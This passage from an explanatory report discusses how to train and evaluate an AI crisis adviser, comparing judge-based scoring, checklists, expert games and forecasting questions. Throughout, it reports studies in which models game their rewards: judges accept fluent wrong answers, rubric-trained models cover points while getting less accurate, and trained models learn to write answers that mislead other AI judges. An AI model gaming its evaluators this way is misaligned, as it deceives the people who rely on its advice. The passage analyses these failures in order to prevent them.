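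Larger judges and more data generally gave better results, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments produced no explicit law for the amount of preference data. So a developer can't use them to calculate how many expert games would make an adviser safe to train for, say, a thousand steps.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics, with other language models judging whether each solution looked right. The judges didn't see the correct answers. The table shows the smallest model's results on 200 new problems before and after 150 training steps.

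| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

A copy rewarded for correct answers ended at 32%, so the best judge may not have caused the lack of improvement under it. The weaker judges probably did cause the declines under them. The wrong answers were often fluent. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was correct except the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. A crisis memo could similarly be sensible except for one wrong assumption about how a rival will respond, and there would be no answer sheet to check it against.

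Checklists are a common alternative to a single score, but they have the same weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions while a judge marked each item on a list of criteria. Three stronger models checked the judge's marks. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

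The strong judge still couldn't make up for what the checklist left out. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the required points, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. An adviser trained on a checklist of allies, costs and ways out could likewise cover more of those points while its advice got worse.

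Better judges may also lead models to deceive in subtler ways. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that judges that reason before scoring were harder to exploit in simple ways, but that models trained with them learned to write answers that also misled other AI judges. A high score from a second AI judge is therefore not enough to show that an adviser has improved.

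The usual remedy is to stop training when the answers start to get worse. In one version of their method, Ye and Benton had their expert score about 100 answers after every 50 training steps. When the scores fell, they stopped training, collected new assessments and updated the judge. The checks need to be frequent because Ye and Benton found the damage difficult to reverse.

### Safeguards and their limits

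Hiding the end date removes the incentive to attack in a known last round, but a random ending can create another problem. Suppose each round has a one-in-five chance of being the last. The chance that the game continues for ten more rounds is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

An investment that takes ten rounds to produce a return would then help in only 11% of games, so players would learn to neglect it. A developer could instead set a distant end date, keep it secret, and value the final position by having other players continue from it. The end date should also vary widely between games, because an AI system that plays thousands of them will learn when they usually end.

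Changing the scoring rules during training makes any one of them harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left out a random part of a checklist at each training step. With the full checklist, the training judge's scores for answers to medical questions climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% and then declined. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones. But the scientific score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full checklist.

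In crisis games, a developer could vary the weights on casualties, territory and cost within limits the government accepts. Random weights shouldn't replace a decision about what the government values, because an adviser rewarded half the time for ignoring casualties would learn to give them less weight.

Several adjudicators are better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose three referees are each wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in:

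3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10% of cases

If three referees share a blind spot that makes them all wrong in 15% of cases, and make the rest of their errors independently, the majority is wrong in about 16%. Adding more referees with that blind spot could never bring the rate below 15%. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a similar problem among AI judges. When the judges share a doubt about some kind of question, a model trained on their judgments learns to refuse such questions even if it can answer them correctly, and combining the judges into a jury doesn't help. Referees for crisis games should therefore come from different institutions and rule separately before they confer.

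Debriefs may be worth the effort because written reasons seem to make a judge harder to exploit. Ye and Benton trained judges of short stories on assessments from an expert, which was a stronger language model. A judge trained only on the expert's scores stopped being a useful guide within 200 training steps of each update. A judge trained on the full written assessments held up much better, and one trained on the comments alone did equally well. Officials' debriefs may be less informative than the stronger model's comments. People also explain decisions differently once they know the results, so players should write down their reasons before the referees rule.

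Leong suggests asking the people a model will imitate to spell out even the reasoning they would normally skip, and to revisit places where they seem to contradict themselves. He also warns that paying people for training data may encourage them to give the answers the developer wants.

Testing has to use cases that played no part in building the system. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted an LLM judge of software projects until it agreed with human labels on 12 of 15 projects (80%). On all 54 projects, it agreed on 28 (51.9%). If the 54 included the original 15 and the judge still agreed on 12 of those, it agreed on 16 of the other 39 (41%). For the crisis adviser, even unseen games would share the referees' assumptions, so the final test should use real decisions.

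Given two real ceasefires and only the information available when the parties signed them, for example, the adviser could predict which would last longer. At the usual statistical standards, showing that an adviser with a true success rate of 60% is better than a coin toss takes:

(1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √0.24)² / 0.1² ≈ 194 pairs

That is a large number of comparable ceasefires. This test also measures whether the adviser can foresee results. Good advice requires that ability, but having it doesn't show that the adviser would recommend the right terms.

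### Other sources of feedback

Expert games compete with at least three other ways to train or test an adviser.

| Source | Speed | Realism | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert crisis games | Hours or days for years of invented events | Opponents react, but nothing is at stake | Weak when a judge stands in for the game |
| Forecasting questions that resolve | Usually a day to several months | Real events, but rarely the effect of a choice | Strong, unless the answer leaks |
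| Past decisions with later knowledge hidden | Immediate, because the results are known | Real choices, but only one option has a result | Weak if the model remembers the case |
| Expert grading | Minutes or hours | As realistic as the case, but the grade is an opinion | Moderate, with written reasons and new grades |

Forecasting has the strongest evidence. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about politics, business and other news. The model saw only articles published before each question's cut-off date, and a separate program used later articles to determine what had happened. All the events took place after the model's original training data ended.

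They then tested the model on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gets 0.25. Training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179.

A score of this kind rewards honesty about uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. The expected penalty for each answer is:

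saying 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

saying 90%: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

Exaggerating increases the expected penalty, and eloquence can't change whether the event happens. A model can still cheat by finding the answer. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web during training, so they needed several filters to block anything published after a question's cut-off date. The model's calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often events happened, improved by 30% to 40%.

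Forecasting questions are also far more plentiful than expert games. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on about 50,000 questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a daily cycle in which a model answers questions at 8 p.m., the system looks up the results the next evening, and the model learns from them.

AI forecasters are now close to professionals on such questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, which is another reason to choose panel members carefully instead of just adding more.

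We can infer little from these results about horizons of several years. All 297 questions that Metaculus scored in its spring 2026 contest resolved between January and May. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that such short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point is correct. The questions in Turtel and colleagues' training data were also short-term, resolving within days or weeks.

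Most of these questions also aren't about what a decision would change. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. A bad economy the following year would not show that electing the party did harm. Sanctions raise the same difficulty, since governments often impose them in disputes that are already getting worse. The Forecasting Research Institute is using replayed Freeciv games to study whether AI systems can predict the effects of a choice. A game may therefore be useful for testing how well a forecaster understands cause and effect, even if it is a poor source of strategy.

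*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that forecasting rewards are also sparse and noisy. They may teach a model to answer with how often similar events usually happen, which is often a good forecast but not much help in an unusual crisis.

The results of past decisions are already known, so a model can be trained on outcomes that took years to appear without waiting for them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to identify which of two research ideas succeeded. Reinforcement learning alone led the model to exploit the reward and leave its reasoning incomplete, so the researchers first trained it on examples of complete reasoning. Crisis decisions would be harder to use because there are fewer of them and they differ more from one another.

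Hiding what happened later from a language model is also difficult, because it may recognise Vietnam or the Cuban missile crisis even with the names changed. Using only events from after its training data ends keeps the results out of that data, but leaves only recent decisions, whose long-term effects are still unknown. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, reports from its own tests that a newer model can also look like a better forecaster than an older one even if its training data doesn't include the outcome. The newer model may have better data on the period just before the event and search for evidence more effectively.

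A developer could combine these sources by having the crisis adviser attach a forecast to each recommendation. For example, the adviser might support sanctions in a real dispute and give a 60% chance that the blockade will end within 30 days. If the government imposes the sanctions, the developer can check that forecast a month later. Experts could grade the adviser's reasons straight away. The developer would then need games mainly for the option the government rejected, such as the naval escort, because its real result can't be observed.
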